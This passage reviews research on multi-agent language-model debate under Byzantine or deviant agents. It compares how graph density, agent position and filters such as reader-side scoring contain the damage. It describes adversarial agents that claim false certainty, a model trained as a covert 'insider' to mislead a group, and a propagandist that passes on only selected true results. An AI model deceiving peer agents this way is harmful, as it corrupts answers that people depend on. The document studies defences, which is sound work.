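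Allowing more rounds didn't make up for the lack of a filter. With six or nine Byzantine agents, unfiltered groups agreed in only one of 60 trials across limits of 10, 20 and 30 rounds. With two Byzantine agents, the success rates at those limits were 40%, 70% and 20%, but these are rough estimates because each comes from only ten trials.

The designer also doesn't need to know the exact number of liars. Anand and Pappas set the filter to remove six values from each end when the group contained zero, two or four Byzantine agents, and all 30 trials ended in agreement. But the filter also helped when there were no Byzantine agents. All ten of those trials ended in agreement, compared with six of ten without the filter. The filter removes twelve of about fifteen proposals, which leaves every agent with nearly the same two or three middle values. So part of its success probably comes from making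 the task easier, whether or not anyone is lying.

This filter also handles these liars best, because they pushed toward the extremes that it removes. Anand and Pappas note that a smarter adversary could propose values inside the honest range. The filter kept working with more than seven Byzantine agents, where the theory offers no guarantee, and this also suggests that these liars were far from the worst possible.

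On a second, incomplete graph, Anand and Pappas checked every possible partition of the agents and found that the graph met Vaidya and colleagues' condition for up to four Byzantine agents. With four or fewer, unfiltered agents usually reached agreement, and the filter added little. Anand and Pappas suggest that the graph was connected well enough to make the group robust without the filter. But a complete graph is at least as robust as any other graph of the same size, and unfiltered agents did badly on the complete graph, so something else must explain the difference. Anand and Pappas did not test a ring.

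### Scoring the message instead of trusting the sender

Most debates are about answers in words, which an agent can't sort from lowest to highest, so a filter for debate needs another way to rank messages. CP-WBFT, an earlier method, asks each agent how confident it is and gives more weight to confident answers. A liar can defeat this method by claiming to be certain.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) propose that the agent reading an answer should score it. In their Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent solves the problem, then uses its own model to rate the correctness of its own answer and each neighbor's answer from 0 to 1. Of the neighbors' answers that it rated below its own, it discards up to *F*, starting with the lowest. It then reads the remaining answers with their scores and keeps or revises its own.

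This filter needs only an (*F* + 1)-robust graph, while a filter for numbers needs a (2*F* + 1)-robust one. A false number can be too high or too low, so a filter for numbers has to remove values at both extremes. This filter removes only the messages with the worst scores. In an (*F* + 1)-robust graph, every agent has at least *F* + 1 neighbors, so at least one message always survives. The surviving links still let information from at least one agent reach all the others.

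Lee and colleagues tested seven agents over six rounds. In most tests, four were strong models, two were weaker but honest models, and one was an adversary. The researchers set *F* to 3, counting the two weak agents as potentially faulty along with the adversary. The adversary repeated an answer that the weak model had given to a different question, and claimed a confidence of 1.0.

The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of all seven agents, including the adversary, before and after communication. The sparser graph has 18 of the 21 possible links, the fewest that reach the required robustness.

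| Questions | Graph | Trusting the sender's confidence | Scoring by the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 harder problems | 18 links | 52.3 → 43.6 | 50.1 → 53.1 |
| | Complete | 52.7 → 42.3 | 53.7 → 54.1 |
| MATH-500 | 18 links | 56.5 → 53.7 | 56.1 → 62.6 |
| | Complete | 56.6 → 45.5 | 55.7 → 62.1 |
| Common sense, 30 questions | 18 links | 69.5 → 37.1 | 68.6 → 66.7 |
| | Complete | 69.0 → 14.3 | 69.5 → 69.5 |
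| Common sense, five benchmarks | 18 links | 46.6 → 39.6 | 46.8 → 47.9 |
| | Complete | 46.7 → 34.7 | 46.9 → 48.9 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 18 links | 60.5 → 21.0 | 62.4 → 61.4 |
| | Complete | 61.9 → 0.0 | 61.4 → 58.6 |

Agents that trusted the stated confidence lost accuracy in every test. On AIME with the complete graph, all of them ended up wrong on every problem. Agents that did their own scoring roughly kept their accuracy or improved. A random graph with the same robustness gave similar results.

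Corrections also got through. On MATH-500, the weak agents improved from 42–44% to 55–60%, while the strong agents rose from about 68% to 71–72%. On AIME, the strong agents lost 5 to 10 points, but most of this loss doesn't show in the average because the weak agents gained.

One test pitted four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, against three adversaries. On HMMT-25, another set of competition problems, the honest agents started with every answer right. After six rounds, 10% of their answers were right when they trusted stated confidence, compared with 93% when they did their own scoring. But four right answers out of seven form a majority, so a plain vote with no communication would have been right every time. The scoring method limited the harm from communication but didn't make communication worthwhile. It also took 91 model calls per question for seven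 agents, compared with seven for the vote.

The adversary was easy to catch because it answered a different question, which should look wrong to any agent that can solve the problem. A persuasive argument for a plausible mistake would be a harder test. Lee and colleagues also didn't test their method without the discarding step, so it isn't clear how much of the protection comes from that step. The scores alone might be enough, and so might the prompt, which includes a warning that some answers may be malicious and an instruction for agents to keep their own answer if they believe it.

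Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent could give correct neighbors low scores and discard the messages that would correct it. The method can fail in the opposite way for an unsure agent. If an agent rates its own answer at 0.1 and a false answer at 0.2, the filter keeps the false answer, because it removes only answers that score below the agent's own.

None of these experiments tested reader scoring on a sparse graph. Even the sparser graph lacked only three links. In a further test with nine agents, each agent had at least four neighbors, because a 4-robust graph requires it.

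### Why one theory asks for more links and the other for fewer

The harm a liar does in one exchange is the number of agents that read its message multiplied by the extra chance that each is misled. Adding links always increases the number of readers, but the two theories differ on how it changes the extra chance.

In the epidemic model with a fixed exposure per link, the extra chance stays the same no matter what else the agent reads, but when agents compare answers, it falls with each additional honest neighbor. The table applies this to the six-agent example at *p* = 0.8. The last column assumes that the extra chance for every reader of the liar is the same as on the ring.

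| Neighbors per agent | Readers of the liar | Added chance of error when agents compare | Extra agents wrong when they compare | Extra agents wrong with constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.256 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.192 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.123 | 0.49 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.102 | 0.51 | 1.28 |

With constant risk, the complete graph is two and a half times as harmful as the ring. When agents compare answers, the harm is almost the same at every density, though it is highest with three neighbors because four answers can tie. Which graph is safer then depends on the quality of the honest agents. At *p* = 0.9, the liar misleads an extra 0.32 agents on the ring and 0.18 on the complete graph. At *p* = 0.6, it misleads an extra 0.58 on the ring and 0.86 on the complete graph, so even when agents compare answers, fewer links are safer if the honest agents' answers are poor.

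Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Agents that trusted stated confidence had no defense against a liar that claimed certainty, much like agents in the epidemic model. These trusting agents lost less accuracy on the graph with 18 links than on the complete graph in all five tests in the table, probably because fewer of them read the liar directly. Agents that scored the answers themselves did about equally well on both graphs. The random graph fits the explanation less well, since the trusting agents lost more accuracy on it than on the complete graph when solving the harder MATH problems.

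Corrections also depend more on links when agents compare answers. Zhang and colleagues show that the ideas behind robustness also explain how a view spreads when agents adopt it only after enough neighbors hold it. Suppose each of six agents switches to an answer only when at least two neighbors hold it. On the complete graph, any two agents with the right answer can convince all the others. On the ring, they can convince only an agent sitting directly between them. The answer then spreads no further, because no other agent has two neighbors who hold it.

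Under this rule, an agent that alone has the right answer convinces nobody on either graph. A reader that only counts answers can't distinguish it from a lone liar, and the value filter would also discard its message if it lay at the edge of the range. More links make it easier to outvote a single agent, whether it is lying or is the only one that is right. With scoring, the reader could tell the two apart if it can recognize the right answer.

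## What happened when a deviant agent was placed in different graphs?

Experiments that move a deviant agent around a graph suggest that its position matters more than the graph's density. A deviant at the hub of a sparse star did about as much damage as one on a complete graph, but a deviant at an outer node did none. However, the clearest of these tests measured whether agents agreed, not whether their answers were correct.

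### An insider in a game of agreement

Ju and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as an "insider" that misleads a group while taking part as an ordinary member. In their number game, five honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B started at random positions between 0 and 20 and had 20 rounds to gather at a single position. Some had instructions to be stubborn, some suggestible and some neutral. Each agent saw only its neighbors' positions and latest messages.

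The sixth agent was either the insider or, for comparison, another honest agent. Each row of the table shows how often the other five agreed with one another in 800 games with the insider and 800 with the honest agent.

| Graph and place of the sixth agent | Density | Agents that read it | Agreement with a sixth honest agent | Agreement with the insider | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
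| Complete | 1 | 5 | 38.4% | 17.7% | −20.6 |
| Star, at the hub | 1/3 | 5 | 24.1% | 1.8% | −22.4 |
| Chain, in the middle | 1/3 | 2 | 12.9% | 2.5% | −10.4 |
| Ring | 2/5 | 2 | 10.9% | 1.7% | −9.1 |
| Chain, at the end | 1/3 | 1 | 2.6% | 4.2% | +1.6 |
| Star, at the edge | 1/3 | 1 | 80.4% | 88.1% | +7.7 |

The stars and chains have the same density, but the insider's effect on them ranges from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 8. The number of agents that directly read the insider predicts the loss much better than density does.

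The smaller drop in agreement on the ring is weak evidence that the ring protected the honest agents. Without the insider, honest agents on a ring agreed in only 10.9% of games, so the insider couldn't have lowered agreement by more than 10.9 percentage points. The insider prevented 84% of the agreements that the honest agents would otherwise have reached on the ring, compared with 54% on the complete graph. At the end of the chain, agreement was already so rare that the insider could hardly lower it.

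Agreement was common despite the insider only when the insider was at the edge of the star. But the hub in those games was a stubborn honest agent. Only the hub read the insider's messages, and it would not change its position, so the other agents could converge on it. In the comparison with a neutral honest agent at the hub, agreement was only 24.1%. The result therefore depends on which kind of agent is at the hub as well as on the insider's distance from the other agents.

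A stubborn hub does no harm in this game because every position is equally good. In a debate, a stubborn hub would block both false claims and corrections from the edge. If the hub itself were wrong, no other agent could correct it.

The similar losses on the complete graph and at the center of the star probably have different causes. On the complete graph, the honest agents could still read one another, so the loss presumably came from what the insider wrote. On the star, the honest agents were linked only through the hub, so replacing an honest hub with the insider misled them and also removed their only way to coordinate. A silent hub would also have stopped them from coordinating, but Ju and colleagues didn't test one, so the effect of the misleading messages can't be separated from the effect of lost coordination.

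The size of the loss on the complete graph is also uncertain, because it varied among four batches of games with a standard deviation of 17.5 points, nearly as large as the loss. But a separate test on complete graphs supports the finding. With four to eight honest agents, the insider lowered agreement after 20 rounds by 24 to 33 points, and the drop was not consistently smaller in larger groups.

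Ju and colleagues trained the insider on a complete graph of four agents and did not retrain it for the other graphs. An insider trained on a ring or a chain might do more damage in that graph.

### The same approach in a debate

The number game has no wrong answer, so it can't show whether an insider makes a group less accurate. Even if an insider keeps a group from agreeing, the group's vote can still be correct.

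In a separate test, Ju and colleagues trained an insider for debate and placed it with three honest agents on a complete graph. The agents debated 400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro for three rounds, and the researchers repeated the test three times. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% without an attack to 25.4% with the insider, and the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 69.1% to 25.6%.

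The untrained model, prompted to mislead, lowered accuracy only to 61.0%. Studies that use a prompted deviant may therefore badly underestimate what a trained one can do. The debate test didn't vary the graph, so it doesn't show whether a ring would have contained the trained deviant.

Filters like those in the theory of Byzantine agents were also tested against this harder adversary. With one filter, each agent ignored the dissenting neighbor whose answer had the least support, and accuracy under attack rose from 25.4% to 46.1%. Another filter, adapted from the scoring method of Lee and colleagues, used a model to rate each message, and accuracy reached only 36.8%. The scoring method had worked well against an adversary that answered a different question, but it recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to plausible arguments for the wrong option.

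Training the honest agents worked much better. Ju and colleagues fine-tuned them to prefer replies that matched the agents' own answers from debates without an attack. After this training, their accuracy was 68.8% under attack and 71.3% without one.

This training could also make agents resist corrections, since it rewards keeping an earlier answer whether or not it is right. Accuracy without an attack did not fall, so there is no sign of a large loss of corrections. But Ju and colleagues report only accuracy here, and it could stay the same if the agents accepted fewer corrections and also made fewer harmful changes.

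### Hostile and honest hubs in a Stag Hunt

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) tested a different kind of coordination. Four agents played the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player chooses to hunt stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone chooses hare, the players who chose stag get nothing. A player who chooses hare always gets 3. Before choosing, each agent sent a one-word message.

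The main group contained one copy each of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In some conditions, a program set up to mislead the others replaced one of them. Each condition had 20 trials of five rounds.

| Who hears whom | Deviant | Honest agents' choices that were stag | Honest agents' points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | none | 89% | 8.0 |
| Everyone | one | 50% | 1.5 |
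| Ring | none | 35% | 2.4 |
| Star | none | 24% | 2.3 |
| Star | at the edge | 28% | 2.2 |
| Star | at the hub | 13% | 2.6 |

Cooperation on the star was already low without a deviant. Adding one at the edge caused no measurable further loss, and adding one at the hub lowered cooperation by 11 points. When every agent heard every other agent, the deviant lowered it by 39 points. These results don't fit El Mir and colleagues' conclusion that the star and the deviant compound each other's damage.

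Low cooperation is also a poor measure of how many agents the deviant misled. The deviant never hunted stag, so the four agents could never succeed together. Any honest agent that chose stag got nothing, which made hare the best response. The honest agents scored highest when the deviant was at the hub, because more of them chose hare. When everyone heard everyone, half of the honest agents' choices were still stag.

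The low cooperation on the ring and the star without a deviant seems to come from the prompt. Agents in those conditions were told that other players' messages were hidden, and their instructions included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" When El Mir and colleagues hid the same messages without telling the agents, and also left out the number of players, cooperation was 100% on the ring and 88% on the star, so missing messages alone did little harm. El Mir and colleagues don't say whether the agents in the stars with a deviant knew about the hidden messages, although the low cooperation there suggests they did.

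Which model the deviant replaced may also have affected the comparison between hubs. On the ring, Llama chose stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, while Mixtral and DeepSeek did so less than 10% of the time. The deviant replaced a random model in each trial, so with 20 trials per condition, one condition could have had more of the cooperative models left among its honest agents.

The ring never included a deviant, so the experiment can't be used to compare containment on a ring and a complete graph. El Mir and colleagues also didn't measure lost corrections directly. The closest equivalent would be an honest agent's warning that another player can't be trusted, but they didn't measure whether such warnings changed anyone's choice.

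### The cost of one deviant in corrections and errors

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured corrections, but only on a complete graph, where every agent reads all the others. Three agents debated for five rounds. Two of them ran the same model in every condition. The third was another copy of that model, a different model acting honestly, or that different model prompted to mislead.

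The largest effects occurred with two copies of Llama-3.1-70B working on 262 hard mathematics problems, with each debate run three times. The different model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The table covers only the two Llama agents. Its columns for corrected and lost answers show changes during the first exchange, as percentages of all answers compared before and after it.

| Third agent | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost (estimate) | Accuracy before the exchange | Accuracy after it | Final accuracy |
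|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 1.3 | 3.6 | 44.3 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 27.3 | 1.3 | 43.8 | 69.8 | 71.1 |
| Deviant gpt-oss-120b | 4.4 | 13.9 | 43.7 | 34.2 | 21.8 |

The estimate of right answers lost is the accuracy before the exchange, plus the corrections, minus the accuracy after the exchange. It is rough because the reported corrections exclude answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

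After one exchange, the Llama agents were about 36 points less accurate with the deviant than with the honest gpt-oss-120b. Most of that gap, nearly 23 points, came from losing the honest agent's corrections, and about 13 points came from right answers that the Llama agents gave up. Over the remaining exchanges, accuracy with the deviant fell by another 12 points.

Cutting the link to the third agent would have prevented most of the damage from a deviant agent, but would have given up the much larger benefit of an honest one. Nilayam and colleagues calculate that, for the Llama agents, a new agent would have to be 98% likely to be deviant before adding it did more harm than good. They base this threshold on the share of changed answers that ended up wrong, which was 89% with a third Llama and 90% with the deviant agent. That share changes little when the agent is deviant, because it counts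 a change from one wrong answer to another as harmful and was already close to its maximum.

Final accuracy gives a more cautious answer. The honest agent raised it by 29.3 points over a third Llama, and the deviant lowered it by 20.0. The two balance when the chance that the new agent is deviant is

$$\frac{29.3}{29.3 + 20.0} \approx 59\%$$

The same calculation gives different limits for other models. Two GPT-4.1 agents on the same problems ended at 74.8% with a third GPT-4.1, 81.4% with the honest agent and 74.5% with the deviant, so the limit is 96%. Two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, on easier arithmetic problems, ended at 40.1%, 43.7% and 33.2% in the same three cases. Their limit is 34%, because these weaker agents gained less from an honest newcomer than they lost to a deviant one. These limits assume a deviant prompted to mislead, and one trained to mislead would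 presumably lower them.

Nilayam and colleagues also tested whether an honest agent could protect a group that already contained a deviant. They considered only questions that every honest agent initially answered correctly. In a group of two honest Llamas and one deviant Llama, at least one honest agent had switched to a wrong answer by the end on 30.8% of these questions. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the honest Llamas, this happened on only 6.1%. Some of the improvement may have come from gpt-oss-120b being harder to mislead, since it was one of the two honest agents counted. The result still fits the idea that a link to a good honest agent can offset a link to a deviant one.

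### Faulty agents in ready-made systems

Two studies from 2024, both using models that are now old, ranked graphs by how well they withstood a bad agent. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. The researchers either prompted one agent in each system to make mistakes or put mistakes into its messages.

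Performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat one, the agents exchange messages as equals. A hierarchical system adds an agent that oversees these exchanges.

The systems differed in much more than their links. The linear systems had three or five agents, and the faulty one was the agent that wrote the code or its equivalent. One hierarchical system was a debate between two agents with a judge, and one of the debaters was faulty. The judge could therefore choose the other debater's answer, while the later agents in a linear system had no other answer to choose. Huang and colleagues give this as a reason for the difference in results. One flat system had only two agents, so a single faulty agent was half of the group.

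The ranking is therefore better evidence for having more than one agent do the same work than for any particular graph. Huang and colleagues also found that adding a reviewing agent and telling the others to challenge what they read together recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems. This measures how much corrections can help, but not how many a missing link would block.

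Later work on security also gives no fixed ranking of graphs. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested chains, stars and meshes on harmful tasks rather than with a deviant member. The mesh had the lowest rate of harmful behavior on one benchmark, while on another the star had the lowest and the chain the highest.

### Position against density

The other study from 2024, *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues), comes closer to separating the effects of position and density. It put one agent prompted to mislead among five honest ones, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents answered 153 true-or-false questions about facts, 127 commonsense questions and 113 mathematics problems, first alone and then in nine rounds of revision.

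Yu and colleagues tested a chain, a ring, a branching tree, a star and a complete graph. The deviant's reported centrality scores match those of an agent at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star. Their star also had more links than an ordinary one. Its efficiency score matches that of a star whose outer agents form a ring, with 10 of the 15 possible links.

The table shows the average accuracy of the five honest agents, in percent, before the first exchange and after the last.

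| Graph | Links | Honest agents that read the deviant | Facts | Commonsense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Tree | 5 | 2 | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Star with an outer ring | 10 | 5 | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Complete | 15 | 5 | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

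Yu and colleagues conclude that better-connected graphs are more vulnerable, but the complete graph, which has the most links, had the second-highest final accuracy on facts and the highest on mathematics. The differences on mathematics are small enough to be noise.

All five honest agents read the deviant on both the star and the complete graph, so the two graphs differ only in the links among honest agents. Each honest agent reads two other honest agents on the star and four on the complete graph. The loss on facts was 28.2 points on the star and 13.7 on the complete graph, and the loss on commonsense questions was 10.6 points on the star and 5.4 on the complete graph. The extra links roughly halved the losses, as one would expect if agents compare the answers they read.

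Fewer links to the deviant also helped. On facts, honest agents lost 9.3 points on the chain, where only one of them read the deviant, and 15.7 on the ring, where two did. The chain is also a longer path, so a false claim from its end needs more agents to pass it on. The deviant was at the end of the chain in these tests, which may be one reason chains looked safe here but lost up to 11.8% in the attack test by Shen and colleagues.

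The deviant didn't always keep to its claim. On the factual questions, its own accuracy rose sharply after it read the other agents' answers and settled near 50%. In a test of recognizing stereotypes, its accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% on the complete graph but never passed 10.9% on the tree. This suggests that corrections spread more in denser graphs, even to the agent that was supposed to mislead. But part of the complete graph's resilience may then come from the deviant abandoning its claim, which a more persistent one would not do.

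The accuracy figures show only the net effect of corrections and errors, and Yu and colleagues don't count how many corrections each graph passed on or blocked. On the complete graph, honest agents' accuracy on mathematics rose from 87.1% to 89.6% over the first two exchanges, so some corrections must have gotten through. It then fell to 85.8%. On the chain, accuracy fell from the first exchange onward.

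The advantage of extra links also depends on how many agents are deviant, because links protect an agent only if most of the messages they carry are honest. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of deviants from none to five on the mathematics problems, accuracy on the complete graph fell from 89.4% to 44.3%. The chain was the most accurate graph in five of their six settings.

If the deviant is equally likely to be any of the agents, the expected number of agents that read it directly is the average degree, which is the density times *N* − 1. For six agents, this is 5 on the complete graph, 2 on the ring and about 1.7 on an ordinary star, so the star is the safest of the three by this measure. If an attacker can choose which agent to take over, the highest degree matters instead, and that is 5 on the star and still 2 on the ring. The star therefore exposes fewer agents directly than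 the ring only if its hub is honest.

These limits hold only if agents have no other way to communicate. If they can also leave messages in shared files, for example, their actual communication graph may differ from the one the designer intended.

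## What does slower agreement gain and cost?

A claim takes more exchanges to cross a sparse graph than a dense one, so agents on a sparse graph take longer to agree. Li and colleagues suspected that this slower agreement was part of the reason their sparse debates did well. Philosophers of science had already made a similar argument about researchers, using simulations in which a group that agrees quickly can agree on the wrong thing and never find out.

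### A good treatment dropped too soon

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example of four medical researchers who know the success rate of an old treatment well but don't know whether a new one is better or worse. Each researcher tests whichever treatment looks better to them, and only tests of the new one provide any information.

Suppose the new treatment is better, but researchers C and D, who test it, both get disappointing results. A disappointing result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each disappointing result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

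| Researcher | Tests at first | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | Belief after reading both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | old | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | old | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | new | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | new | 0.66 | 0.46 |

All four now favor the old treatment. Nobody tests the new one again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

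If D had not read C's result, D's belief would have fallen only to about 0.56. D would have run another test, and a better result could have restored the others' belief. Arranging the four in a ring would prevent D from reading C's result only if C were opposite D, because neighbors still read each other.

### The simulation

Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. It works as follows:

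1. Each agent starts with a random belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
2. Each agent tries the treatment it favors 1,000 times. The old one succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%.
3. Each agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using its own results and those of its neighbors.
4. The agents repeat this until they have all given up on the new treatment or are all more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

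The agents know that the new treatment's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, with ε = 0.001 here. After *s* successes and *f* failures,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{s-f}$$

Only the excess of successes over failures matters. With a difference this small, 1,000 trials of the better treatment give a misleading result, with more failures than successes, about 46% of the time.

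Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each graph. At every group size, agents in a ring settled on the better treatment more often than agents in a ring with an added hub, who did better than agents in a complete graph. He also tested every possible connected graph of six agents. All of them succeeded in between 80% and 90% of runs, but their average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Losing any one link would have split four of the five most reliable graphs in two. The five fastest graphs were at most three links short of complete.

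Density predicted success better than any other property of the graph. Having some agents with many more links than others made no difference in itself. Such differences did matter when experimenters moved a deviant around a graph, probably because the simulated agents, unlike the deviant, are all honest, so a hub is no more likely to be wrong than any other agent.

Sparse graphs did better because fewer agents switched at once. After disappointing results, about four times as many agents changed treatment on the complete graph as on the most reliable graph. When only one agent was still testing the new treatment, that agent was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round on the complete graph. But Zollman acknowledges the drawback that "[w]hen bad information is contained so too is good information."

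His figures also cover only cases where the new treatment is better. If the old one is better, every graph eventually settles on it, but a sparse graph takes longer.

### Only on hard problems

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage usually disappears. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the advantage was under two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upward. By the formula, a batch of 1,000 trials has more failures than successes about a quarter of the time at 51%, but only about one time in twenty at 52.5%. When misleading batches are that rare, agents in the complete graph hardly ever make the mistake that the ring prevents.

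Larger groups also have less to gain from slower agreement, because they collect more data. With 100 agents and the original 50.1%, agents in the ring always found the better treatment, and those in the complete graph found it in 99.12% of runs. The ring took about a hundred times as long, with an average of 1,977 rounds compared with 20 for the complete graph.

The ring helped most when groups were small, the options were nearly equal and each round brought little data. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it is odd to withhold data from anyone under these conditions. They suggest keeping the links and either using researchers who are more stubborn or more willing to explore, or requiring more evidence before anyone drops a theory.

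The group also has to agree in the end. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited information or extreme starting beliefs can keep both options under consideration for long enough. When the two conditions were combined, the disagreement never ended and the group failed to settle on the truth. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that maintaining a variety of approaches does harm when a successful theory is already available and scientists are slow to adopt it.

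Delay helps the simulated researchers in a narrow range of cases, when the group is small and the question is hard, because they collect fresh data every round and that data eventually leads them back to the better treatment. Debates between language models also tend to have few agents and hard questions, but in an ordinary debate no new data arrives after the question. The agents reconsider the same problem and one another's answers. Delay could still help if they check their work again, run code or look something up between exchanges. It gains nothing if they mostly repeat what they read, as in the urn model of Choi and colleagues.

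### Simulated searchers and real ones

When a group searches for solutions to a complicated problem, everyone can end up copying a decent solution before anyone finds a better one. Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated agents that copied a neighbor's solution if it was better than their own and otherwise tried changing their own. Networks that spread solutions quickly did better early on, but slower networks found better solutions in the long run.

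In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) tested this with people in 256 online experiments with groups of 16 and got the opposite result. Networks that spread information quickly did better, even though the type of problem should have favored slow ones. Every participant had three neighbors in every network, so the networks differed in how fast solutions traveled but not in the number of links.

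Evidence from human groups is mixed. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers and see their neighbors' scores. Rosenstock and colleagues think those results suggest that less connected groups do better on harder searches. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, found that the effect of network structure depends on what the group is looking for. In their 16-person networks, dense clusters led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories.

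Differences in how people or agents copy solutions may explain part of the disagreement. Daniel Barkoczi and a colleague compared two rules, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* Copying the best visible solution is fast and works well in a network where information spreads slowly. Copying the most common solution is slow, because a solution needs several adopters before it spreads, and it works better in a well-connected network. Debating agents often adopt the majority answer among those they read. If that is their main rule, they are already slow to take up a new answer, and a sparse graph slows them further.

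Unlike debaters, the participants in these groups could see how well a solution scored, so they could safely copy a better one. A debater has no score to check and can easily change a right answer to a wrong one while trying to improve it.

### Misleading with true results

Everyone in those studies was trying to find the best answer. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Holman and Bruner that adds biased agents, who only try to win the others over to their view. Connected networks do better than sparse ones in that model, which reverses the earlier ranking. A biased agent keeps pushing in the same direction, so time alone doesn't correct its influence the way it can correct for an unlucky batch of data.

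A biased agent can mislead others without lying. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modeled how tobacco companies influenced policymakers. The companies promoted independent research that favored them, and funded more research but published only the convenient results. Both methods could be extremely effective, even against policymakers who updated rationally on all the evidence they had.

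An illustration with the earlier formula shows how this depends on links. Suppose 20 honest scientists each test a treatment on ten patients. It works 60% of the time, and the only other possibility anyone considers is 40%. An average test has six successes and four failures, which is an excess of 2 in favor of the treatment. But about 17% of tests have more failures than successes. A propagandist who reads all 20 scientists and passes on only those tests contributes an average of −0.47 for each scientist whose work the reader hasn't already seen. If the reader sees *m* tests directly, the average total is

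$$2m - 0.47\,(20 - m)$$

| Honest tests the reader sees directly | Average net evidence for the better treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 | −6.9 |
| 2 | −4.5 |
| 3 | −2.0 |
| 4 | +0.5 |
| 20 | +40.0 |

A reader who sees fewer than four honest tests moves toward the wrong conclusion on average, even though every result is genuine, because the reader takes the selected results at face value. Checking each message for truth wouldn't help, so a filter that scores messages one at a time would probably miss the problem too.

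The first row describes a star with the propagandist at the hub, where each scientist sees only their own test and whatever the hub sends. The last row describes the complete graph, where everyone has already read everything the propagandist could select. On a ring, the propagandist reads only two scientists and has little to choose from. Each of its neighbors sees two honest tests directly (their own and one neighbor's) and at most one selected test, for an average of about +3.5 after one exchange. The main danger is a deviant that reads much more than its audience, such as a summarizer that writes a digest for all the debaters.

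### Do language models use the extra time?

Li and colleagues found that agents took longer to agree in sparser debates. This happened on reasoning problems and when judging chatbot replies, and with both GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Once all the agents agreed, they very rarely changed their answers.

That last observation is the closest thing in debate to the abandoned treatment, because in practice agents stop searching once they all agree. Li and colleagues suggest that later agreement leaves room for more deliberation, and compare this with the benefit a single model gets from reasoning longer. But they did not test whether the extra rounds improved accuracy. Those rounds could also have occurred because the right answer was slow to emerge.

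On a ring, disagreement may never end. Suppose eight agents sit in a ring and each adopts the majority answer among its own and its two neighbors'. Agents 6, 7 and 8 share a wrong answer, and the rest are right. Each wrong agent has at least one neighbor who agrees with it, so it stays wrong. Each right agent stays right for the same reason, and no answer ever changes. On the complete graph, where every agent sees every answer, the right answer would have a five-to-three majority, and all eight agents would adopt it after one exchange.

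In the reverse case, where only agents 6, 7 and 8 are right, the complete graph eliminates the right answer immediately, while the ring preserves it forever. But the answer never spreads around the ring, so the vote still goes five to three against it. Preserving a correct minority helps only if something later gives the other agents a reason to change their answers.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether later rounds help by stopping their debates with random peers at round 3, after two exchanges, instead of round 14. With GPT-4o-mini on five benchmarks, the short debates averaged 77.33%, slightly higher than the full-length debates at 76.87%, and used about 12,400 tokens per question instead of 57,400.

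They repeated the comparison on three benchmarks with four models. Here the answers at rounds 3 and 14 come from the same debates, so the difference between them is the effect of the last eleven exchanges. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Round 3 | Round 14 |
|---|---|---|
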